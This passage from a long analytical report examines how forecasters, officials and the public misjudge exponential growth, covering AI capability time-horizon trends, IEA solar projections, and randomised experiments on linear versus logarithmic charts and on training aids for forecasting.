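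The report also contains a compounding error. Bengio and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. At the upper end of that range, they write, models could need 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. But a sixfold yearly improvement compounds to about 1,300-fold in four years, while 10 to 100 times fits a yearly factor of two to three. This may be a drafting slip, because the same chapter correctly compounds fivefold yearly growth in training compute to roughly 3,000-fold. Still, expert reviewers didn't catch the error in several rounds of review, and it makes fast progress look slower than it would be.

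The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures its own curve for cybersecurity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives more detail about its growth rate than the other documents do. The time horizon is the length of self-contained hacking task that a model can complete with 80% success, with a cap on how much text the model may process. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more.

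In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Someone writing a two-year plan would have allowed for eightfold growth using the first estimate and 34-fold growth using the second. To test how much the second estimate depended on any one model, AISI left out one at a time and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range is much narrower than the gap between the two estimates because it doesn't cover errors in the task lengths or what the next models will do. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI wrote that it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction".

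In their RAND review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues use METR's 50% time horizon to give two dates for AI that can carry out week-long projects. (Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.) Extending the long-run trend gives the late 2020s, while extending the faster recent trend gives late 2026 or early 2027. In November, METR measured GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, which matches the second date. Giving both dates is more useful than averaging them, because readers can see how much the forecast depends on the period used to fit the trend.

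*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) has the briefest treatment of growth curves. It reports a poll of 1,007 likely US voters and is meant to inform policymakers, among others. One sentence in it states that the length of tasks AI can complete autonomously has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. A legislator who relied on it would not learn that these are mostly software tasks, or that "can complete" might mean succeeding in half of attempts.

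| Document | Success rate | Task domain | Interval on the doubling time | More than one future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | 80% | Software | None | Four scenarios, without probabilities |
| AISI | 80% | Cybersecurity | 4.1–5.0 months if one model is left out | No projection |
| Sarma and colleagues | 50% | Not given with the trend | None | Two dates, one for each pace |
| AI Policy Institute | Not given | Not given | None | None |

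No document in the table gives a full confidence interval for the doubling time. This matters less when a document describes several possible futures, because an official who plans for both of Sarma and colleagues' dates has already allowed for a large error in the growth rate.

### What survives retelling

AISI also fitted a line to METR's data, excluding Claude Mythos Preview, and estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete at 80% success doubles every 4.2 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* attributed this finding to METR, omitted the success rate, and described what was doubling as "AI software-engineering capability" rather than task length.

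Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in an email responding to the results that cyber capabilities were advancing "much faster than we expected" and that this was already starting to create real risks for organisations, according to an article reposted on longform.social. The first remark fits AISI's revision of its doubling time from eight months to 4.7. The curve alone doesn't support the second, because AISI had cautioned that its results do not show how AI would perform against defended systems. It isn't clear from his statement whether Narayan had a doubling time in mind. He may have been thinking of the simulated company networks that Mythos had broken into.

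AISI tracks the pace of AI capability growth to help governments prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses. To find out whether the revised doubling time changed the Centre's advice, a researcher would have to interview the people who wrote it or see their drafts.

### Solar forecasts that stayed flat

Official forecasters have a longer record with growth curves outside AI. The best-known case is the solar forecasts of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy countries and publishes the influential *World Energy Outlook* every year. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted 13 years of the IEA's solar projections against actual installations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) quotes his conclusion that the IEA had assumed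 since 2002 that solar "would hardly grow or even contract".

Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the pattern behind the chart. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay about the same, so projected total capacity grew in a straight line. In Levy and Tasoff's model, a reader who neglects compounding makes much the same projection.

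The IEA's solar forecasts were far too low. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's news site Unearthed, reports that outlooks published between 2002 and 2010 forecast 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) of new solar in 2015, when the world added 50 GW. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the IEA's main scenario that year had annual installations falling to 90 GW by 2035. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* reports that they passed 600 GW in 2025. Growth from 50 to 600 GW in ten years is about 28% a year, a doubling time of 2.8 years. The IEA underestimated this growth even though it was much slower than METR's trend and the agency had a new data point every year.

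Greenpeace campaigns for renewable energy, but a broader check points the same way. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland examined every outlook from 1993 to 2022 and summarise their study in pv magazine. They found that the IEA had largely been right about total energy demand and had greatly underestimated solar. Even its 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had solar installations peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040, barely more than the 593 GW installed in 2024. (The LUT team has its own scenarios with far more solar, so it isn't a neutral judge of how much the world will need.)

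The IEA's demand projections have been accurate, so it is hard to argue that the agency is simply bad at forecasting. Total demand changes slowly, so flattening its trend loses little accuracy. Most energy series probably behave more like demand than like solar, and forecasters who work with all of them may have learned to flatten trends, which fails for solar. This applies Harvey and Reimers' ecological explanation of trend damping to professional forecasters.

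Commercial forecasters had similar trouble. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 BloombergNEF expected between 124 and 157 GW of solar installations in 2021, and later raised this to between 160 and 209 GW. But the IEA may also have favoured established industries. *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000-2020* (Teske, 2020) found that the IEA was too optimistic about nuclear power, which a general habit of underestimating growth wouldn't explain.

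### The defence that scenarios are not forecasts

According to Hoekstra's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (pv magazine USA, 2020), the IEA replied that its outlook contains scenarios, not forecasts. The scenario he plotted assumes that governments keep their current policies and add no new ones. If they then subsidise more solar, that condition no longer holds, so the projection hasn't failed.

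This is a fair point about any single year, but Hoekstra answers that critics have allowed for policy changes and still found the projections far too low. Policy changes could explain the whole record only if governments had added large unplanned subsidies every year, which they did not always do. Errors in the first year of each projection are also hard to excuse, since policies have little time to change, and pv magazine USA notes that most of the projections were already wrong by then. A proper test would put the policies that governments adopted into the IEA's model and see whether it reproduces the growth, but Hoekstra says outsiders can't see how the model works.

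Readers use the IEA's scenarios as forecasts anyway, and the agency's wording encourages this. Its *World Energy Outlook 2024* says the stated-policies scenario gives a sense of the energy sector's "direction of travel". When the agency widened its range of scenarios a year later, many people asked which was most likely, according to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*. The new range included a revived scenario based only on existing laws, with much higher demand for fossil fuels. Energy Central's *IEA's back to the future policy analysis* reports that the oil exporters' group OPEC took this scenario as proof that oil and gas demand would not peak, while the IEA called it one possible pathway.

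A report from the US Senate Energy Committee called the IEA's decision to drop its Current Policies Scenario short-sighted, and the agency brought the scenario back after pressure from the Trump administration, according to Carbon Brief. The OECD's four AI scenarios could become the subject of similar political disputes, because they have no probabilities attached and anyone can pick the one that suits them and cite the OECD for it.

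The IEA does publish forecasts under that name in a separate series. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency expected nearly 600 GW of new solar in 2025, which was close, and about 3,600 GW between 2025 and 2030. If that period covers all six calendar years, the average is 600 GW a year, so the forecast is flat again. Lopez and colleagues expect annual installations to reach 1,000 GW before the period ends. The IEA may be right this time, because growth in 2025 was only around 12%. A forecaster who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be right, but we can't tell from the earlier misses which year that will be.

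### Births, and the same habit in reverse

The UN's population forecasters also seem to flatten trends. Astral Codex Ten shows a chart of countries with declining birth rates. Births kept falling at a steady pace, but successive UN projections had the decline levelling off, so the forecasts were too high. Someone who flattens every trend will underestimate both AI progress and how fast the price of a given AI capability will fall.

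The chart is weaker evidence than the solar record because it covers countries where the decline continued and leaves out those where a forecast of levelling off may have been correct. South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling last year, so its latest projection might be more accurate. Such charts are also cited loosely. Astral Codex Ten attributes the solar projections to a "World Energy Organization", apparently from the initials of the *World Energy Outlook*.

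### Officials as readers

Energy and population agencies employ specialists who spend years on a single curve, while a legislator may spend a minute on one. Whether legislators and civil servants read growth curves better than other people is therefore a separate question. The experiments described so far don't settle it, because they tested students, members of the public, AI researchers and forecasters. Even the March 2020 experiment on coronavirus cases measured how ordinary people misjudged the epidemic, although the people deciding on lockdowns had more power to act on a misjudgement.

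Officials may do better because they can ask an analyst to do the compounding, but only if they notice that a calculation is needed. Mathematical training may help some of them, though it doesn't reliably remove the bias. The IEA's record shows that professional staff and a large model don't guarantee accurate forecasts either. The IEA published its forecasts after internal review and under political pressure, so we can't infer from them how any of its employees would have extended the curve alone.

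### A rule that depends on a slope

Some decisions depend directly on how steep a curve is. Anthropic's threshold, for example, is twice the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research.

Applying the rule requires choosing a scale. An exponential trend measured in hours always speeds up, so the company would cross the threshold repeatedly even if the doubling time never changed. The rule makes sense only on a scale where normal progress is a straight line, such as Epoch's index or the logarithm of the horizon.

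Using the *best* sustained period as the old pace will usually overstate it, because the highest of several noisy measurements is more likely to be too high than too low. Suppose the true pace was the same in three earlier periods and each measurement has a typical error of 15%. On average, the highest of the three will be about 13% above the true pace, so the company would have to speed up by a factor of about 2.25 to cross a nominal threshold of 2.

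The current pace is uncertain as well. If the true speed-up is r and the logarithm of the estimate has a standard error of s, the chance that the estimate exceeds 2 is

Φ((ln r − ln 2) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. METR's interval for Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, implies an s of about 0.16. The table uses that value to compare three ways of reading the rule.

| True speed-up | Alarm if the estimate exceeds 2 | Alarm if the whole 95% interval exceeds 2 | Alarm if any of the interval exceeds 2 |
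|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4% | under 0.1% | 56% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 29% | over 99.9% |

A company that waits until the whole interval is above the threshold of 2 will usually miss a speed-up of 2.5. One that acts as soon as the interval includes 2 will raise a false alarm more than half the time when the speed-up is 1.5. The better rule depends on how much harm each mistake does. Sarma and colleagues weigh the harm from dangerous capabilities released without safeguards against the harm from rules that burden small companies and prevent research. They note that people easily underrate the second kind of harm because it is spread out and slow to appear.

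Requiring the speed-up to be "sustained" adds another delay. If the company measures progress over the past 12 months and the pace suddenly jumps to 2.2 times the old one, the average takes ten months to reach twice the old pace, even with perfect measurements, because it still includes months from before the jump. A six-month window would cut the delay to five months. But if models come out at the same rate, the shorter window makes the error in the slope about 2.8 times as large. This raises the chance of a false alarm at a true speed-up of 1.5 from 4% to roughly 25%.

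A rule based on a capability level would avoid some of these problems. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reassess their plans when AI can complete software projects of several weeks without help, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. METR's horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two, but with a four-month doubling time that would shift the reassessment by only four months. A systematic error in the human timings would distort a level more than a slope, and a level doesn't show whether AI caused the progress.

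They also advise against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached near-maximum scores on tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could have specified in advance. A trigger that only requires officials to review their plans is easier to defend, and a false alarm would take up only a few meetings.

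Under Anthropic's rule as Cotra describes it, the company itself has to judge whether AI caused the speed-up. It also holds the unreleased models and spending records that anyone else would need to check that judgement. METR's assessment gave outsiders a second opinion, but with redactions. Sarma and colleagues expect AI companies to be reluctant to share such measurements because of competitors and what regulators might do with them. They recommend common standards for monitoring how much AI research AI is doing, and forecasters independent of the companies they assess. A regulator could go further and set the scale, baseline and window before the next measurement, so a company couldn't choose them after seeing the result.

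## Experiments on how growth is displayed

In spring 2020, newspapers and governments published epidemic curves every day, some on linear axes and some on logarithmic ones. Several research groups ran randomised experiments to test which version people understood. These experiments are the best guide we have for how to draw an AI capability curve, although nearly all of them used epidemics or invented data.

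### The same deaths on two axes

In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of American COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. Half saw a linear axis and half a logarithmic one. One question was whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. In the linear group, 83.79% answered correctly, compared with 40.66% in the logarithmic group.

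The regression results imply that 92% of the linear group but only 10% of the logarithmic group correctly answered a similar question about an invented disease. Guessing would have given about 50%, so most of the logarithmic group must have made the same mistake. Suppose deaths rise from 5,000 to 11,000 in one week and to 22,000 in the next. The second week adds more deaths (11,000 against 6,000), but the first has the larger growth factor (2.2 against 2). On a logarithmic axis the curve therefore rises more in the first week, and anyone who compares the two rises by eye will wrongly conclude that more deaths were added that week.

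Participants also forecast total deaths a week ahead. The actual figure was 54,256. The average forecast was 63,429 in the linear group and 71,250 in the logarithmic group, or 17% and 31% too high. Romano and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if it fell within the 95% interval of a standard statistical model, about 49,200 to 62,600. Roughly 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group were accurate by this standard. The linear group did better, but more than half of each group gave a forecast outside even the 99% interval. The two groups were about equally confident.

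The averages were too high, which is odd because people often underestimate growth. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (2020), for example, median forecasts of COVID-19 cases were closer to a straight line than to the real curve. But a few very large guesses can raise an average, so the typical participant may not have overestimated.

The way the graphs were labelled may also have put the logarithmic group at a disadvantage. A reader of the researchers' blog post noticed that the linear axis had a label every 10,000 deaths, while the logarithmic axis had none between 10,000 and 100,000. On the logarithmic axis, the gap between the real figure and the group's average forecast is only about an eighth of the distance between two labels. The reader also suspected that asking for a forecast four weeks ahead, or asking whether transmission had slowed, might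 have favoured the logarithmic graph. Romano and colleagues agreed that they couldn't rule this out.

### Do the axes change what people want done?

Romano and colleagues also report that the choice of axis changed people's attitudes. In their main analysis, the group shown the linear axis was more worried about the health crisis and wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed for longer, but was less supportive of closing them in the first place and less willing to wear masks.

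These results are much weaker than the ones on comprehension. In a simple comparison of the two randomly assigned groups, none of the differences is significant at the usual 5% level. The linear group wanted businesses closed for about 68 days and the logarithmic group for about 65. The difference grows to 17 days only when the analysis adjusts for other variables, including participants' answers to the comprehension questions.

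Adjusting for people's answers is a problem because the axis itself had changed those answers. About nine in ten people shown the linear axis answered correctly about the invented disease, compared with one in ten shown the logarithmic axis. Comparing people who gave the same answer therefore compares most of one group with an unusual minority of the other, which loses the benefit of random assignment. Romano and colleagues also mention a Canadian experiment in which the axis had no effect on people's responses.

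Ryan and Evers, in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, found a more consistent effect on how fast the epidemic seemed to be growing. In one experiment, 265 people rated growth on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.3 for linear graphs and 4.48 for logarithmic graphs of the same data. Ratings of danger (5.85 and 5.67) and support for strict government measures (5.42 and 5.16) differed much less.

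The effect on personal behaviour is less clear. In a larger experiment with 891 people, those who saw logarithmic graphs planned smaller increases in mask use and social distancing. Romano and colleagues' adjusted results for masks show the opposite, and in Ryan and Evers' smaller experiment the axis made no difference to either behaviour. It seems safe to conclude that a logarithmic axis makes growth look slower to the public, but it is still unclear whether this changes what people do.

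If this carries over to AI, a campaigner could make progress look more alarming by plotting it on a linear axis, and a company could make the same data look calmer by using a logarithmic one.

### Forecasts from both axes

Ryan and Evers also asked for numerical forecasts. In the first experiment, 266 people saw real case counts from the United States, Singapore, Japan and Poland, and predicted the totals one, three, five and ten days ahead. In the second, 403 people did the same for an imaginary country whose cases grew by a known exponential formula. Most predictions were too low, 77% in the first experiment and 72% in the second.

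The logarithmic axis led to larger errors on average, by about 14,000 cases in the first experiment and 900 in the second. But these figures come from an analysis that Ryan and Evers chose after seeing the data. The tests they had registered in advance showed no significant difference in either experiment. They argue that those tests barely limited the influence of extreme answers and did not account for each person making several predictions. Both objections are reasonable, and later experiments in the series also showed larger errors on logarithmic axes, but the change of method is still a reason for some caution.

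The logarithmic axis seems to have made forecasts more scattered without reliably raising or lowering them. People who saw it were more likely than the linear group to forecast too high with the real data, but less likely to with the imaginary country. The two groups' average forecasts did not differ significantly in either experiment.

Logarithmic axes may not help readers of AI charts compare growth rates. Ryan and Evers showed 384 people graphs of cases in three countries with different growth rates and asked which country's cases would double soonest. People did no better with a logarithmic axis than with a linear one, even though the answer on a logarithmic axis is the line that is steepest at the end of the graph. In another experiment, only 43% could identify the main feature of a logarithmic graph after reading an explanation. A video of under two minutes on how such graphs work reduced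 the difference in perceived growth between the axes but did not remove it.

### Picking out the odd curve

Some of the best results for logarithmic axes come from a task that requires no knowledge of them. In *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*, Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024) used a test modeled on a police lineup. Each of 311 participants looked at sets of 20 small graphs without numbers on the axes. In each set, 19 graphs came from one formula and one came from another, and participants had to pick the odd one out.

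Participants picked out the odd graph 65.3% of the time on logarithmic axes and 47% on linear ones, where guessing would give 5%. They did better on the logarithmic axis in four of the six combinations of curves, sometimes by a wide margin. When the other graphs were nearly straight, the axis made no difference to finding a strongly curved graph, and people found a moderately curved one more often on the linear axis. Changing the axis changes which graphs look straight, and Robinson and colleagues explain the pattern with an earlier finding that a curve among straight lines is easier to spot than a straight line among curves.

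A logarithmic axis helps readers judge whether AI progress is speeding up, because steady exponential growth appears as a straight line and a change in the growth rate bends it. On a linear axis, the curve steepens whether or not the growth rate rises, so readers have to judge how much it steepens. However, the experiment by Robinson and colleagues is only indirect evidence for this use. They made all the curves start and end at about the same heights, because people would otherwise have picked the one that ended highest. To do this, they added a constant to the exponential formula, so the test measures sensitivity to curvature rather than to growth rates as such.

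### Drawing the rest of the curve

In a second experiment, the same team gave people a graph that stopped halfway or three-quarters of the way across and had them draw the rest with a mouse. The data grew either slowly or a little more than twice as fast. *Human perception of exponentially increasing data displayed on a log scale* (Robinson, 2022) reports that people clearly underestimated fast growth on the linear axis and did better on the logarithmic one. In early results from *Pandemics, Graphics, and Perception of Log Scales* (Robinson, Howard and Vanderplas, 2022), the axis hardly mattered for slow growth, and people still underestimated fast growth somewhat on the logarithmic axis.

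Their third experiment tested how accurately people read numbers from graphs. Participants saw the populations of fictional creatures (Ewoks and Tribbles) and estimated values such as the population in a given year, the increase between two years and the doubling time. People read large values less accurately from the logarithmic axis, because they rounded their answers or stayed close to a labelled gridline. With either axis, many also misunderstood the question of how many *times* larger the population had become.

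That last mistake could affect any text that accompanies an AI chart. Some readers take "four times longer" to mean "four times as long", while others take it to mean five times as long. Giving both numbers, such as "from three hours to 12", avoids the confusion.

### Why the experiments disagree

Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the experiments asked people to do. Romano and colleagues asked which week had more deaths, and a linear axis suits that question because it makes differences easy to see. A logarithmic axis suits people who have to extend the curve, because it turns exponential growth into a straight line. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found both effects in one study. People made more errors when describing data on logarithmic axes, and linear axes led to misleading predictions.

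The effect of a logarithmic axis on forecasts depends partly on whether participants draw a line or name a number. Robinson's participants only had to extend a straight line, which a logarithmic axis makes easier. Ryan and Evers' participants also had to convert the line's height into a number of cases, which a logarithmic axis makes harder because a small misreading means an error of thousands of cases. The length of the forecast matters too. Over a single week, a curve is nearly straight on either axis, so Romano and colleagues' participants had little to gain from the logarithmic one.

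This account explains less well why people failed to rank countries by doubling time. They can evidently see differences between lines on a logarithmic axis, since they found the odd graph in the lineups. But to rank the countries, they also have to know, or learn from the chart, that a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

Experience with logarithmic scales may not be enough to prevent people from misreading them. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) compared logarithmic axes with other designs for showing values that span many orders of magnitude. Participants' familiarity with logarithmic scales had little or no relation to how well they did. Romano and colleagues cite two studies in which even experts had trouble with logarithmic graphs. An AI company that publishes a logarithmic graph for a technical audience is probably still confusing some readers.

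Charts of Epoch's capability index (ECI) may confuse readers in the same way, because a straight line on them also corresponds to roughly exponential growth in task length, and the linear axis doesn't indicate this.

### Doubling times and dates

Changing how growth is described in words can help as much as changing a graph's axis. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked people to estimate the benefit of public health measures that slow an epidemic. Participants were given growth as either a percentage or a doubling time, and estimated either how many cases the measures would prevent or how much time they would gain.

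In two common versions, most participants drastically underestimated the number of cases avoided. Expressing growth as doubling times reduced the bias. When the question was about time gained, the median participant answered correctly. A second experiment, which Schonger and Sele published in 2021, also found a much smaller bias with doubling times than with growth rates.

A doubling time of four months is the same as growth of 18.9% a month, and Levy and Tasoff's formula for partial compounding predicts that people's estimates would improve only slightly if they were given the doubling time instead of the monthly rate. For a quantity that starts at one hour, the correct figure after two years is 64 hours. A half-biased reader would expect 11 hours when thinking in months and 14 when thinking in doublings. If the real improvement is much larger than that, people are probably doing something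 the formula leaves out. With a doubling time they can simply keep doubling (two, four, eight, 16, 32, 64), whereas hardly anybody can raise 1.189 to the 24th power in their head.

Time gained is easier still because it avoids the exponential altogether. The time a quantity takes to grow from h₀ to a level L is

d × log₂(L/h₀)

where d is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. If d doubles, the wait doubles, and ordinary proportional reasoning gives the right answer.

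Asking forecasters for a date instead of a time horizon would change how a disagreement about AI looks. Suppose the time horizon is now 16 hours, and two forecasters expect doubling times of four and seven months. If asked for the horizon two years from now, they would answer about 1,000 hours and 170 hours, a sixfold difference. If asked when it will reach 167 hours, or a month of human work, they would answer in about 14 months and 24 months. An official can act on the dates, for example by scheduling a review for the earlier one. But a ten-month difference sounds much milder than a sixfold one, so a writer who gives only the dates may leave readers thinking that the forecasters nearly agree.

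### Showing how uncertain a forecast is

People estimate uncertainty badly when a chart shows only the data points. In Lawrence and Makridakis' experiment, for instance, students paid too little attention to noise when they drew their own intervals. Charts should therefore show the uncertainty, but the usual ways of drawing it cause other misunderstandings.

The US National Hurricane Center's maps shade the region that a storm may pass through, and the region widens as the forecast becomes less certain. Many viewers think the storm itself is growing. A shaded fan around the trend line of an AI forecast widens in the same way. A reader could take this to mean that AI systems will differ more from one another or become more erratic, when it only means that the forecaster knows less about 2029 than about 2027.

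Error bars have a different weakness, which is that their appearance depends on the scale of the axis. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. On a linear axis, the upper part of the bar is almost eight times as long as the lower part (54 hours versus 7), which suggests that the model is probably far better than the estimate. On a logarithmic axis, the upper part is only about twice as long, which suggests a moderately lopsided measurement. An interval also doesn't show how likely the values inside it are, so a reader may treat 5, 12 and 66 hours as equally plausible.

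Sampled outcomes avoid some of these problems. The designer draws a handful of equally likely futures as separate lines or dots instead of shading a region. For example, a forecast might be 64 hours in two years, with a 95% interval from 16 to 256 hours. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic axis, ten equally likely results would be about 20, 31, 40, 49, 59, 70, 84, 103, 133 and 205 hours. An official who wants to know the chance of passing 100 hours can count three in ten, but would need a statistics package to work it out from the interval alone.

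The dots also have drawbacks. Ten outcomes can't show a one-in-a-hundred risk, and a reader may treat a single line as *the* forecast. Like most intervals, the dots leave out uncertainty about which kind of curve to fit unless the forecaster includes it.

### Choosing a format for METR's chart

*Graphical Perception in a Pandemic*, a talk by the statisticians behind the lineup experiment, argues that no single chart is best and recommends choosing and testing a chart for a particular purpose. The table applies this advice to METR's time horizons. Its recommendations are inferences from studies using epidemic and invented data.

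| Reader's question | Suggested format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How long are the tasks that this model can do? | The horizon and success rate, written next to the dot | People misread large values on logarithmic axes |
| How many hours did the new model add? | Linear axis | Differences appear as distances |
| Is progress speeding up or slowing down? | Logarithmic axis with labelled guide lines | A bend stands out against a straight line |
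| Where does the current trend lead in two years? | Logarithmic axis, a stated doubling time and the projected values in numbers | Drawing is easier on this axis, but reading off the result is harder |
| When will the horizon reach a month of work? | A range of dates | The median person reasons correctly about time gained |
| How likely is it to pass a certain level? | Equally likely outcomes that the reader can count | An interval doesn't give the probability |

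Guide lines are the easiest of these improvements to make. Some pandemic charts had diagonal lines for reference, and METR's charts could have one for a doubling time of four months and another for seven. Readers would then only have to see which line the dots follow. They wouldn't have to interpret a slope on a logarithmic axis, which is where Ryan and Evers' participants seem to have failed.

Annotating the chart directly also saves readers work. People see an overall trend at once but compare individual values slowly, often one pair at a time, and a chart of 15 models contains 105 pairs. A designer who wants people to notice one pair has to highlight it and put the explanation beside it, because a separate legend makes them look back and forth and remember colours.

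A linear axis can also mislead readers when a chart compares two companies or countries. Two rising curves that are always the same vertical distance apart seem to get closer where they are steep, because readers judge the gap by the shortest distance between them. A rival that trails by a constant three hours on the vertical axis would appear to be catching up.

Romano and colleagues suggest printing linear and logarithmic graphs side by side as an alternative to using the linear axis alone. They considered testing this, but chose to have two larger groups of participants rather than add a third that saw both graphs. They expected people who saw both to rely on the linear one. If so, adding the logarithmic graph would do newspaper readers no harm, and analysts could still use it.

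The epidemic results might not carry over to AI. Readers need no explanation of what a death is, but they may misunderstand a time horizon so badly that the choice of axis hardly matters. Most people also know roughly that an epidemic grows because each infected person can infect several others, whereas they have no simple mechanism in mind to tell them whether growth in AI capabilities should continue.

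In the drawing experiment, people did well with logarithmic axes by continuing a straight line, but doing the same on METR's chart may turn out to be wrong. A format that helps people avoid underestimating exponential growth could make them overestimate growth that is about to level off. Adding a slower and a faster continuation to the chart, each labeled with its assumption, would at least show that the straight line is not the only possibility.

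METR or a government office could test such a chart on ordinary readers before publishing it. They could ask 20 people what the last dot means, whether progress has sped up and what they expect in two years. If one in ten readers would misunderstand some part of the chart, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will misunderstand it.

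## Trials of training and forecasting aids

Officials will keep coming across charts that nobody has tested on readers, so researchers have also tried training readers. They have taught people how axes work, had them practise compounding and taught them to forecast with probabilities. Many of these lessons helped immediately. It is much less clear whether people remember them months later or can apply them to a chart of AI progress.

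### Two slides in Vilnius

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues taught 95 undergraduates in Vilnius, 47 studying foreign languages and 48 computer science. Each student saw invented COVID-19 case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. The students described the data in three questions and predicted what would happen next in two.

Before the lesson, 86% of students with the linear axis correctly read off the number of Spanish cases on day 6, compared with 42% of those with the logarithmic axis. The right answer was 300, but many chose 500. The point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, which on a logarithmic axis is √(100 × 1,000), or about 316. Students made better predictions with the logarithmic axis, where 96% saw that the Czech outbreak would develop like Spain's and not like Finland's smaller one, compared with 60% with the linear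 axis.

The lesson was two slides long. Students shown the logarithmic axis read that each label is ten times the previous one and that the small marks between labels are unevenly spaced. Those shown the linear axis read that outbreaks can differ in size and timing, and that students should compare the three curves. Both groups then answered the same questions about the same data again, using graphs with extra labels and gridlines.

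| Question | Languages, before | Languages, after | Computer science, before | Computer science, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases on day 6 (logarithmic axis) | 50% correct | 58% | 35% | 89% |
| When cases rose more (logarithmic axis) | 42% correct | 73% | 42% | 96% |
| Change in the gap between two countries (logarithmic axis) | 50% correct | 54% | 58% | 89% |
| Czech cases on day 10 (linear axis, correct answer 640) | 282 on average | 406 | 414 | 615 |

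On the question of which country the Czech outbreak would resemble, students who saw the linear axis improved from 61% to 93%, and the computer science and language students gained about equally. On the other questions, the computer science students learned more, although they had not done significantly better before the lesson. On the day-10 forecast, the lesson closed 89% of the gap between the computer science students' average and the right answer, compared with 35% for the language students. With about 24 students per cell, each percentage could easily be off by 20 points. The difference between the two groups' gains was statistically significant only for the first question in the table.

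If the pattern holds, a ministry that sends everyone the same two slides will help its statisticians more than its lawyers. Before the lesson, the computer scientists were also more confident but not significantly more accurate, so asking staff whether they need help would be a poor way to choose whom to teach.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from learning. The study had no control group that answered the questions twice without a lesson, and people who are asked a question again may guess that their first answer was wrong. The extra labels also made the day-6 value easier to read. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues wonder whether the content of the slides mattered or the slides just prompted people to think more slowly. They suggest comparing the lesson with a plain instruction to look carefully. Because the retest followed immediately and used the same data, the study can't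 show whether the students could read a different chart a week later.

### Working through the doublings

In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested two simpler aids on Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. More than 500 adults took part in each experiment, according to a press release reposted on therapytoronto.ca.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* tested a three-sentence warning, which told people that many forget the virus spreads faster each day and that US cases were doubling every three days. People who read it gave estimates of the past week's cases that curved upwards more than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more. But the control group never learned the doubling time, so the reminder about faster spread may have contributed little.

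Schonger and Sele asked 459 Swiss students, none of them in science or engineering, whether other people's forecasts of exponential growth would be too low. Students who said yes still drastically underestimated the growth themselves. Giving students the doubling time instead of the daily growth rate raised their median forecast for a month later from 15,000 disease cases to 256,000, still well short of the correct answer of about a million.

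The other aid in the American experiments broke the forecast into steps. All participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead. One group first estimated the number for four dates in between, three days apart, so that each step was a single doubling. This group's final estimates were 173% higher than the control group's.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the exercise with 124 German political science students in November 2020. They also advised the group that received help to double the number every three days. That group's average forecast was 142% higher than the control group's, close to the American result.

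They also noticed that perhaps 10–15% of participants in the American data had not read the question properly or had answered at random, entering huge numbers from the first step. A few such answers can dominate an average. If 90 people forecast 200,000 cases and ten forecast 5 million, the average is 680,000. The German result suggests that the aid does work, but comparing medians would have been a safer way to measure how well.

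The effect on opinions is less certain. The German students who had help were more willing to accept limits on meeting other people, but not significantly more willing to accept restaurant closures, mask wearing or part-time teaching at schools. With four independent tests, there is almost a one-in-five chance that at least one comes out significant by luck.

Working in steps breaks the forecast into five easy doublings, but it doesn't help forecasters choose the doubling time, which was the source of the error in Cotra's January forecast.

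### The rule of 72 and the value of practice

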